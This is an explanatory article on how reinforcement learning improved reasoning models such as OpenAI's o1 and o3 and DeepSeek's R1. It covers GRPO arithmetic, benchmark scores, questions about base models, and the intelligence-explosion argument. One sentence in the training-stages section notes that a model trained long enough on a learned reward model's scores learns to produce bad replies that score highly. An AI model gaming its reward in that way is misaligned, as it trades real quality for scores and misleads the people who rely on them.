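# Capability jumps from reinforcement learning on fixed base models, 2024–2025

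## How reinforcement learning improves a model that is already pretrained

Between September 2024 and the end of 2025, several AI developers reported large gains on tests of mathematics, programming and science from further training of pretrained models. The main cases are OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. These are reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought, before giving an answer. Their developers credited much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied it to a model it had released only a month before R1. It is harder to establish what OpenAI started from.

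The gains matter partly because pretraining a leading model has usually taken months. If a developer can improve a model substantially without repeating pretraining, progress can come faster than past release schedules suggested. AI systems that work on their own successors might also make progress faster. Whether the record of 2024 and 2025 supports this depends on how large the gains were, whether the base model stayed the same, and what produced the improvement.

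### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets these weights. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that pretraining a model with 671 billion weights on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or just under two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The resulting base model contains most of the knowledge the finished system will have, but it tends to continue text rather than answer questions.

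Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model worked examples, each a question with a good answer, and trains it to imitate them. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text is much better and there is far less of it. The weakness of SFT is that someone or something has to write the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on R1, adds that answers written by people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that a model could usefully learn.

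Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its answers instead of giving it example answers to imitate. In the method that OpenAI made standard with InstructGPT in 2022, the score came from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. That works for tone and helpfulness, but the second model sometimes gives high scores to bad replies, and a model trained on its scores for long enough learns to produce such replies. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from an open post-training project at the Allen Institute for AI, gave the alternative its present name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Under RLVR, the model earns a reward only if an automatic check confirms its answer. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final number with the known solution, and for a program it runs a set of tests.

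### What stays fixed and what does not

Two finished models share a fixed base model when both were trained from the same saved weights. Pretraining is not repeated, but every step of SFT or reinforcement learning changes the weights, so R1's weights differ from those of its base model.

The clean comparison for R1 is with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model it started from. That model is easily confused with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek made from it. Comparing R1 with the chat model is misleading because DeepSeek had already used answers from an early R1-series model to teach the chat model to reason, so both models have part of the gain.

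The line between the stages has also blurred. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage, in which the model keeps predicting tokens, now on the best web text mixed with examples of step-by-step reasoning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls this stage crucial for getting reinforcement learning to scale and thinks it unclear whether a "true base model", with almost no chain-of-thought ability, still exists. A developer who redoes mid-training can reuse months of expensive pretraining but changes the model that reinforcement learning starts from. A statement that two models share a base may therefore leave unclear whether mid-training was redone.

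### One step of RLVR

Suppose a model is given a competition problem whose answer is a whole number, and it writes eight separate solutions. They differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so one may use algebra and another may try small cases. A program then checks the final number in each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In this example, two of the eight are right.

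The next task is to turn these rewards into a direction for the weights. The method DeepSeek used for R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO gives each answer an advantage, a number for how much better that answer did than its siblings:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

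With two right answers out of eight, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. When every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation for k right answers in a group of G is √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). Here that is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

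Finally, the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly so that every token in the two right answers becomes more probable in its context, with strength 1.73, and every token in the six wrong answers becomes less probable, with strength 0.58. Clipping and a penalty keep the step small. Clipping stops rewarding a change once an answer's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and the penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then answers a new batch of problems, and the cycle repeats. Each step of R1's training used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek ran the pure reinforcement learning version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps.

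Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) need a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves memory and computation.

How much a problem teaches depends on how the group splits:

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
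|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no update | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias in the method, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick add that the total update from a group of answers is still proportional to the standard deviation, so a group split evenly between right and wrong answers changes the model most. The division makes the update shrink more slowly as the split becomes less even.

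If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, there is no contrast for the model to learn from. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open variant of the method, discards such problems and samples others until the batch is full. Using a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight with all right or all wrong answers at 44%.

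The model learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves (the top row of the table), however long the training runs. If it solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer, but it can learn from the rest. RLVR therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek explains its own result in much the same way, saying that pretraining on a great deal of mathematics, code and written reasoning let V3-Base produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This does not prove that there is a ceiling on what the model can learn, because improvement on easier problems may later bring harder ones within reach. But a gain that arrives during reinforcement learning can owe a lot to pretraining.

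The check is also crude, since it covers only the final answer. GRPO in this form gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a false step in a solution that happens to reach the right answer gets the same +1.73 as a sound step. Some valuable work has no easy check. For example, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because it had no reliable way to grade them.

### Attempts, samples and teachers

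The simplest measure of a model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt. For the problem in the example above, pass@1 is about 25%. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

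To estimate pass@k without wild swings, Chen and colleagues draw n answers, more than k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the eight answers above, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 without raising pass@k. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts before training and seven of eight after. Pass@1 on the problem rises from 25% to 88%, but pass@8 stays the same because the model could already find the solution in eight attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore use pass@k with large k to measure what a model can do at all. They acknowledge that in mathematics a model can reach the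 right answer through bad reasoning if given enough attempts, so they read a sample of the solutions by hand.

Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses when it runs, and it grows with the length and number of its answers. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each problem of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, several times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's chart for o1, which plots accuracy against training compute in one panel and against inference compute in the other. In practice, training with RLVR also tends to increase the inference compute used per question, because it lengthens the chain of thought.

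Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used R1's written solutions to fine-tune several much smaller models, which then reasoned far better than the ordinary versions. Distillation takes little compute, and in experiments by Yue and colleagues it could give a model reasoning patterns that its base lacked. But the stronger model has to exist already, so a jump from distillation is evidence about how fast abilities spread and only weak evidence about how fast the best models can improve.

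### Why skipping pretraining would matter

Some researchers expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of improving AI software, with each improvement speeding up the next. Runaway progress of this kind on existing hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that a better training algorithm has no benefit until someone trains a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies such scenarios, estimated that a leading training run takes about three months. It concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it, and that large enough post-training gains might avoid the delay.

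A loop that includes three months of pretraining can complete at most four cycles a year. A pretraining-free loop that needs only four weeks of reinforcement learning could complete about thirteen, if every cycle brought a real gain. The cases of 2024 and 2025 are the best available evidence on whether such a loop could work, because they show what one or two cycles achieved. In those cases, however, people made the improvements.

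The saving from skipping pretraining varies, however. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so starting from an existing base model saved nearly all of the compute. For Beam, a model of comparable total size from October 2026, pretraining took less than four weeks and reinforcement learning took four weeks on more chips, so skipping pretraining would cut the training time by half at best. The argument from speed was strongest in 2024–2025 and weakens as reinforcement learning runs grow.

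### What a case has to show

A reported jump is evidence that a pretraining-free loop could work only if the base model stayed the same. The best proof of this is public weights, which let outsiders measure each stage of training. For example, Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which anybody can download, and released the weights after each later stage. The next best evidence is a technical report that names the starting checkpoint. A company's remark that a new model "builds on" an old one is much weaker, since it could cover a new round of mid-training or a new base altogether.

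The gain must also be real and reasonably broad. Test questions leak into training data, developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and RLVR is used only on subjects where answers are easy to check. Its effect can be narrow. In Tülu 3's largest model, the RLVR stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3, but the average over the whole suite rose only from 79.6 to 80.7, and the score on one programming test fell from 97.2 to 95.9. The model received little reinforcement learning by later standards. Still, to improve AI research, a system needs more than competition mathematics, and the most useful measurements are those that outsiders made on tasks the developer did not train for.

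Finally, the gain must have come from the training. A new model may do better because it writes ten times as much per question, so a fair comparison gives the old model a similar token budget. It may also have learned from a stronger model's answers, sometimes unintentionally. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. And if the base model could already solve the problems given enough attempts, the training has made an existing ability reliable. This is useful, and for many practical purposes it is all that matters, but a training loop that did only this would run out of abilities to make reliable unless something else kept supplying new ones.

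## Company disclosures: from GPT-4o to o1 to o3

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published scores for o1-preview and the unreleased o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It released the full o1 on 5 December. On 20 December, it announced o3 and presented its scores without releasing the model. The o3 released on 16 April 2025 was a different model, so the December version is now usually called o3 preview.

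OpenAI published o1's scores in September 2024, just over three months before it published o3's. The gap looks shorter if measured from o1's release, which came only 15 days before the announcement of o3. o3 went on sale seven months after o1's scores were published.

### What the models scored

OpenAI used GPT-4o, its main chat model from May 2024, as the baseline. Besides AIME, five tests recur in the announcements. GPQA Diamond consists of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix 500 real issues in software projects. Codeforces is a contest website that rates programmers on a scale like the one used in chess. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, and FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI.

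| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% (13.4%) | 74.4% (83.3%) | 96.7% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% (56.1%) | 77.3% (78.0%) | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 41.0% | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1673 | 2724 | 2706 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | about 30% | 75.7% with 6 samples, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
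| FrontierMath | under 2% | under 2% | 25.2% | about 10% |

Figures in brackets are majority votes over 64 answers. For GPT-4o and o1, the first two rows and the Codeforces ratings come from OpenAI's September post, and the SWE-bench scores from its *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. OpenAI showed most of the preview's scores in its December livestream. The preview's Codeforces rating is from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI staff. For the released o3, two sites that collect benchmark results, RankedAGI and losclouds, reproduce OpenAI's launch figures. Their GPQA Diamond scores differ, with RankedAGI listing the preview's 87.7% as the released model's score. Outside testers produced the ARC-AGI-1 results and the released o3's FrontierMath score.

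The largest jump was from GPT-4o to o1. o1 scored 65 percentage points higher on AIME, 27 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond and 865 rating points higher on Codeforces, where a 400-point lead implies about ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points. o1's gains were uneven. Within GPQA Diamond, it gained 33.3 points in physics, 24.5 in chemistry and 7.6 in biology. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it gained 2.8. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

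OpenAI attributes the improvement from o1-preview to o1 directly to further training, so this step deserves more attention than it gets. The AIME score rose from 44.6% to 74.4%, and the Codeforces rating rose from 1258 to 1673. On GPQA Diamond, single-answer accuracy rose from 73.3% to 77.3%, while majority-vote accuracy stayed at about 78%. On that test, the extra training seems to have made individual answers more consistent without improving the model's most common answer.

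OpenAI's December chart compared the o3 preview's 96.7% on AIME with 83.3% for o1. The o1 figure is a majority-vote score, so the like-for-like gain is probably 13 points rather than 22. There was also little room left to improve on AIME. GPQA Diamond accuracy rose by about ten points, and the Codeforces rating rose by 1,051.

OpenAI has published two different SWE-bench Verified scores for o1. Its April 2025 table lists 41.0%, while the competitive programming paper puts the o3 preview 22.8 points above o1, which implies 48.9% for o1. Using the April score for o1 instead would widen the preview's lead to about 31 points. Scores on this test depend heavily on the scaffold, the software through which a model reads and edits files. OpenAI's April figures also leave out 23 of the 500 tasks, which would not run on its machines. Counting those as failures would lower the released o3's score from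 69.1% to about 66%.

### Attempts behind the Codeforces ratings

OpenAI allowed its models ten submissions per Codeforces problem. For o3, it generated 1,162 solutions to each problem and used a learned scoring function to pick ten to submit. On one difficult problem, six of the 1,162 solutions were correct. Ten solutions drawn at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

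The paper lists results for all 102 problems in the 12 test contests, so we can calculate how much this selection helped. With one solution per problem, o3 would solve about 46 problems on average. With ten random solutions per problem, it would solve about 62, and with the ten selected solutions it solved 73. The rating of 2724 is for o3 with ten selected solutions per problem, and its rating with only one would be well below that.

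An OpenAI side project shows most clearly how much improvement came from training and how much from selecting among answers. To compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning from the finished o1 checkpoint, with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The resulting model, o1-ioi, reached a Codeforces rating of 1807, 134 points above o1. Discarding solutions that failed the example tests published with each problem raised the rating to 2092, and a full selection procedure raised it to 2214, a total gain of 407 points from selection. OpenAI did not disclose the compute used for the extra training, so the training gain per unit of compute cannot be calculated.

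Later training taught the model to do some of the selection itself. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with 50 submissions per problem, which an automatic procedure designed by OpenAI's engineers chose from 10,000 candidates by grouping and ranking them. An o3 checkpoint later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI sampled only 1,024 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. In its chain of thought, o3 often wrote a slow but obviously correct program first and checked its fast program against it, although nobody had programmed this check into a selection procedure. This is decent evidence that o3's improvement over o1 came from training and not only from sampling.

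### Where outside tests came in lower

The FrontierMath score caused the most trouble. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2%, when every other model scored less than 2%, according to The Decoder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the test, had expected that level to be at least a year away. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had qualified the result in the livestream, saying that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted by BusinessGhana.

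Crouse's *OpenAI’s o3* (2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results two days after the April release. The released o3 scored about 10%. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) points out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched this one. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more inference compute. Epoch AI had also used an updated set of problems. The model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production version for cost and general usefulness.

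The second problem was OpenAI's access to the benchmark, which Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and it had access to both problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still finalising that set after the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but OpenAI got the 25.2% by testing its own model on questions it had the answers to. The 10% is the safer number, and it is still at least five times the previous best models' score.

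ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, tested the preview itself. It reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the preview solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored about 12 percentage points higher. ARC Prize estimates that the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle at the list price of o3-pro, a later and more expensive version of o3. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle for the same work.

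OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which is a legitimate use of a training set. As far as ARC Prize knew, GPT-4o had no such preparation before it scored 5%. ARC Prize also had no untuned o3 for comparison, so it is unknown how many of the 71 points between GPT-4o and the preview came from practice on similar puzzles.

*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released o3 did worse, scoring 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize did not count the result because the model tended to return answers to easier puzzles first. The released o3 was also much cheaper to run. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor test, it cost $1.22 per puzzle at low and $2.52 at medium, although it solved fewer than 3%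 of them.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could take images as input, had less inference compute and had extra tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles. Any of these changes could explain part of the drop from 75.7% to 53% on ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder reported that the released model still beat o1 by about 20 points. The released model lost much of the preview's lead on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, but its scores on AIME, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Codeforces fell by between almost nothing and five points.

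### The two training curves

OpenAI has shown two charts of accuracy against training compute. The two-panel chart for o1, from September 2024, shows single-answer accuracy on AIME. Accuracy rises smoothly along its logarithmic compute axes, so multiplying compute by a given factor adds a roughly similar number of percentage points each time. The compute axes have no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much compute any dot represents.

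In the text beside the chart, OpenAI explains that "train-time compute" means more reinforcement learning. The dots presumably share a base model, whether they are stages of one long run or several runs of different lengths. If so, this chart is OpenAI's best published evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce large gains on a fixed base model, at least in competition mathematics.

OpenAI showed the second chart in its livestream for the April release. It plots AIME scores of o1 and o3 against compute, but the presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI infers from the chart that the final o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and argues that the axis almost certainly shows only reinforcement learning compute. The lowest o1 point used about a thousandth of the finished o1's compute (a ten-thousandth of o3's), yet it scores around 25% on AIME. If the axis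 included pretraining, that point would be a model trained with a thousandth of o1's total compute, which could hardly do mathematics. GPT-4o, with its pretraining complete, scored only 9.3%.

OpenAI's written announcement supports this reading. OpenAI (2025) compared the growth of reinforcement learning to the earlier growth of pretraining, and said that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The factor of ten is therefore OpenAI's own figure, but its application to reinforcement learning alone is a strong inference. OpenAI has not disclosed the amount of compute it started from. Epoch AI thinks that o1's reasoning training was still well below the scale of the largest training runs, which would help explain how OpenAI could make such an increase within months.

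According to the same sentence, inference compute also rose tenfold, so training may not account for the whole gain. OpenAI says that o3 beats o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost, so longer answers cannot be the full explanation. But latency and cost also depend on model size and on how efficiently OpenAI runs the model. The April chart puts o1 and o3 on one axis as if they differed only in reinforcement learning compute, but it would look the same if o3 had started from a better base model.

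### What OpenAI said about o3's base model

OpenAI's announcements of o1 and o3 do not name the base models. Statements by individual staff are the closest to an official account of the o3 preview. The Decoder reported that Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, attributed its improvement over o1 to a larger scale of reinforcement learning. Jason Wei, another OpenAI researcher, contrasted the three months from o1 to o3 with the one to two years that each new pretrained model used to take, which suggests that o3 did not need a new pretrained model.

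The competitive programming paper is more formal but not much more explicit. It credits "further RL training" for o3's improvement over o1 and o1-ioi, and describes o3 as a model "even further trained with RL". The natural reading is that OpenAI continued training from o1, but the wording does not rule out a new base model followed by a longer run of reinforcement learning. The paper names the o1 checkpoint as the starting point for o1-ioi but does not name one for o3.

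OpenAI tested o3 on Codeforces contests held after its training data ended, the earliest of which was on 23 December 2023. The o3 checkpoint in that experiment was therefore trained on nothing later than 2023, which is consistent with GPT-4o as the base model and makes a base model from late 2024 very unlikely. For the olympiad problems, however, OpenAI used a later version of o3 with what the paper calls "additional fresher training data". The two versions therefore differed in more than reinforcement learning compute, and OpenAI does not explain at which stage of training it added the new data.

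### What outsiders inferred

There is little disagreement about which base model o1 used. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, say that OpenAI made o1 by reinforcement learning on GPT-4o, though they cite no document for this. OpenAI's *o1* documentation page gives the model's knowledge cut-off as 1 October 2023, in line with GPT-4o's.

Early arguments about o3's base model also relied on cut-offs. The opening post of *What is o3's base model?*, an online discussion from before the April release, argued that o3 probably came from GPT-4o, perhaps after some fine-tuning on o1's answers, because o3-mini had the same late-2023 cut-off as GPT-4o and o1. A reply pointed out that OpenAI might have made o3-mini from an older small model, in which case its cut-off would not be evidence about o3. The same commenter said they would change their mind if the full o3 had a cut-off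 later than 2023, which they would take as convincing evidence against GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *o3* documentation gives the released model a knowledge cut-off of 1 June 2024. Its *GPT-4.1* page gives the same date for GPT-4.1, a chat model that OpenAI also released in April 2025.

On this basis, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that there were two different o3s, built on different bases. In its account, the preview, like o1, was GPT-4o with more post-training, possibly starting from a newer version of GPT-4o. This preview was too expensive to sell, and in February 2025 OpenAI said that it would fold the technology into GPT-5 and not release o3 separately. The group suggested that when the cheaper GPT-4.1 turned out well, OpenAI applied its reasoning training to that model and named the result o3, the next free name in the series. It also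 considered GPT-4.5, a much larger model, as the base of the preview, but thought this less likely because of the compute required.

The group's second clue is price, since companies tend to charge more for larger models. OpenAI charges $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, but $2 and $8 for both GPT-4.1 and the released o3. The shared price is at most mild evidence that GPT-4.1 and o3 are similar in size, because a company can change a price without changing the model. By PromptHub's figures, o3 cost $10 and $40 at launch, five times as much as GPT-4.1, and matched its price only after a later cut.

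Prices are even weaker evidence about the preview. Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) that ARC Prize first put the cost of the cheaper run on its 400 public puzzles at $6,677. Dividing by the 111 million tokens it used gives about $60 per million, the same as o1's output price. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, however, and ARC Prize has since revised its estimates twice using the prices of other models, so the match is weak support for some observers' inference that o1 and the preview were the same size.

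### What it means if the base changed

The o3 preview probably shared its pretraining with o1, since the staff statements, the paper's wording and the 2023 data cut-off are all consistent with this. The released o3 is unlikely to have used the same base unchanged, because its cut-off is later. The AI Futures Project doubts that post-training could move a cut-off, and thinks that a developer who wanted to update a model's knowledge would have to pretrain it further on new text, which would in effect create a new base model.

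GPT-4.1 may itself be such a case. Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said in a podcast interview that the full-size GPT-4.1 came from mid-training to update its knowledge, whereas the two smaller versions were new pretraining runs. She did not name the older model that was mid-trained. If it was GPT-4o's base model, and if the released o3 came from GPT-4.1, then OpenAI went from GPT-4o to the released o3 without repeating its main pretraining run, although reinforcement learning started from a changed model. That would still be evidence for fast progress without new pretraining, but it would not cleanly measure what reinforcement learning adds. The AI Futures Project lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as separate base models, which would make the released o3 weaker evidence on both points.

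GPT-4.1's scores suggest that a better starting point could account for part of o3's gain over o1. GPT-4.1 does not write a long chain of thought before answering, yet it scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, where OpenAI's table has GPT-4o at 13.1%. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 54.6%, against 41.0% for o1. A model without o1-style reasoning training thus achieved nearly half of the released o3's 28-point lead over o1 on that test. Some of this may come from GPT-4.1's own post-training rather than its base, and OpenAI may have used answers from its reasoning models in that post-training. Even so, attributing the whole gain from o1 to the released o3 to ten times more reinforcement learning probably overestimates the effect of that training, perhaps by a factor of two on software tasks.

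## Published training reports: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1 than OpenAI did about o1 and o3. It named the base model, released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, and described the training in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which it posted in January 2025 and later expanded. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature that September. The article's supplementary information (2025) adds details of cost and data.

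Of the large cases on record, R1-Zero best isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no supervised stage in between, so the difference between the two models comes from reinforcement learning alone.

### From V3-Base to R1-Zero

Each prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model earned one reward for a correct answer, which a program checked, and another for using the markers correctly. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues explain that they skipped SFT because they suspected human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

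The supplementary information lists about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy used for the drift penalty with the latest version of the model, so the penalty did not keep the model close to V3-Base for the whole run.

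On AIME 2024, R1-Zero started at 15.6%. The January 2025 version of the report gave a final score of 71.0%, whereas Guo and colleagues give 77.9%. The difference is about two of the competition's 30 problems, and the majority-vote score is 86.7% in both versions. A change late in training may explain the higher figure. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped.

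The starting score of 15.6% probably understates what V3-Base could do, because some of the early gain may have come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer. This can't account for most of the 62-point rise, but it probably makes the gain in capability look larger than it was.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words that suggest checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment", a sudden change in how the model reasons. The spike came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, which may explain some of the suddenness.

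Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On MATH, which grades problems by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. At the three easiest levels, the model reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

Outside mathematics, the gains were much smaller. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both V3-Base and R1-Zero on eight other tests. R1-Zero gained about ten points each on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It gained 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On four other tests of knowledge and reading, it gained less than three points on three and fell slightly on one. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, R1-Zero's score fell from 58.6% to 46.6%. The training contained no new encyclopedic text, so the most likely explanation for the SimpleQA gain is that reasoning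 before answering helped the model recall facts it had learned in pretraining.

No software engineering scores are available for V3-Base, so R1-Zero can only be compared with the V3 chat model. R1-Zero scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3. On Aider-Polyglot, which requires code edits in a strict format, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, against 49.6% for V3. Pure reinforcement learning on reasoning questions therefore achieved very little in software engineering, which an AI system would need to do to improve AI software.

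### How DeepSeek built R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and was poor at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages and reported the model's scores after each one.

1. **Cold start (Dev1).** DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. The V3 chat model tidied them. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model copied that style for more examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this small set.
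2. **Reasoning reinforcement learning (Dev2).** This repeated R1-Zero's training with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Large-scale SFT (Dev3).** DeepSeek used the model from the second stage to write about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 other examples, some of them from V3's own training data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. **Final reinforcement learning (R1).** Automatic checks scored the reasoning tasks, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

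| Test | V3 chat | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
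| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6% | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval | 86.1% | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 85.5 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the ones used here date from August 2024 to January 2025. In Arena-Hard, another language model judges open-ended answers. The stage scores come from Guo and colleagues and the V3 scores from *DeepSeek-R1*.

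Cold-start fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and reinforcement learning then added 15 points. But the examples came from R1-Zero, which had already learned to find the solutions through reinforcement learning.

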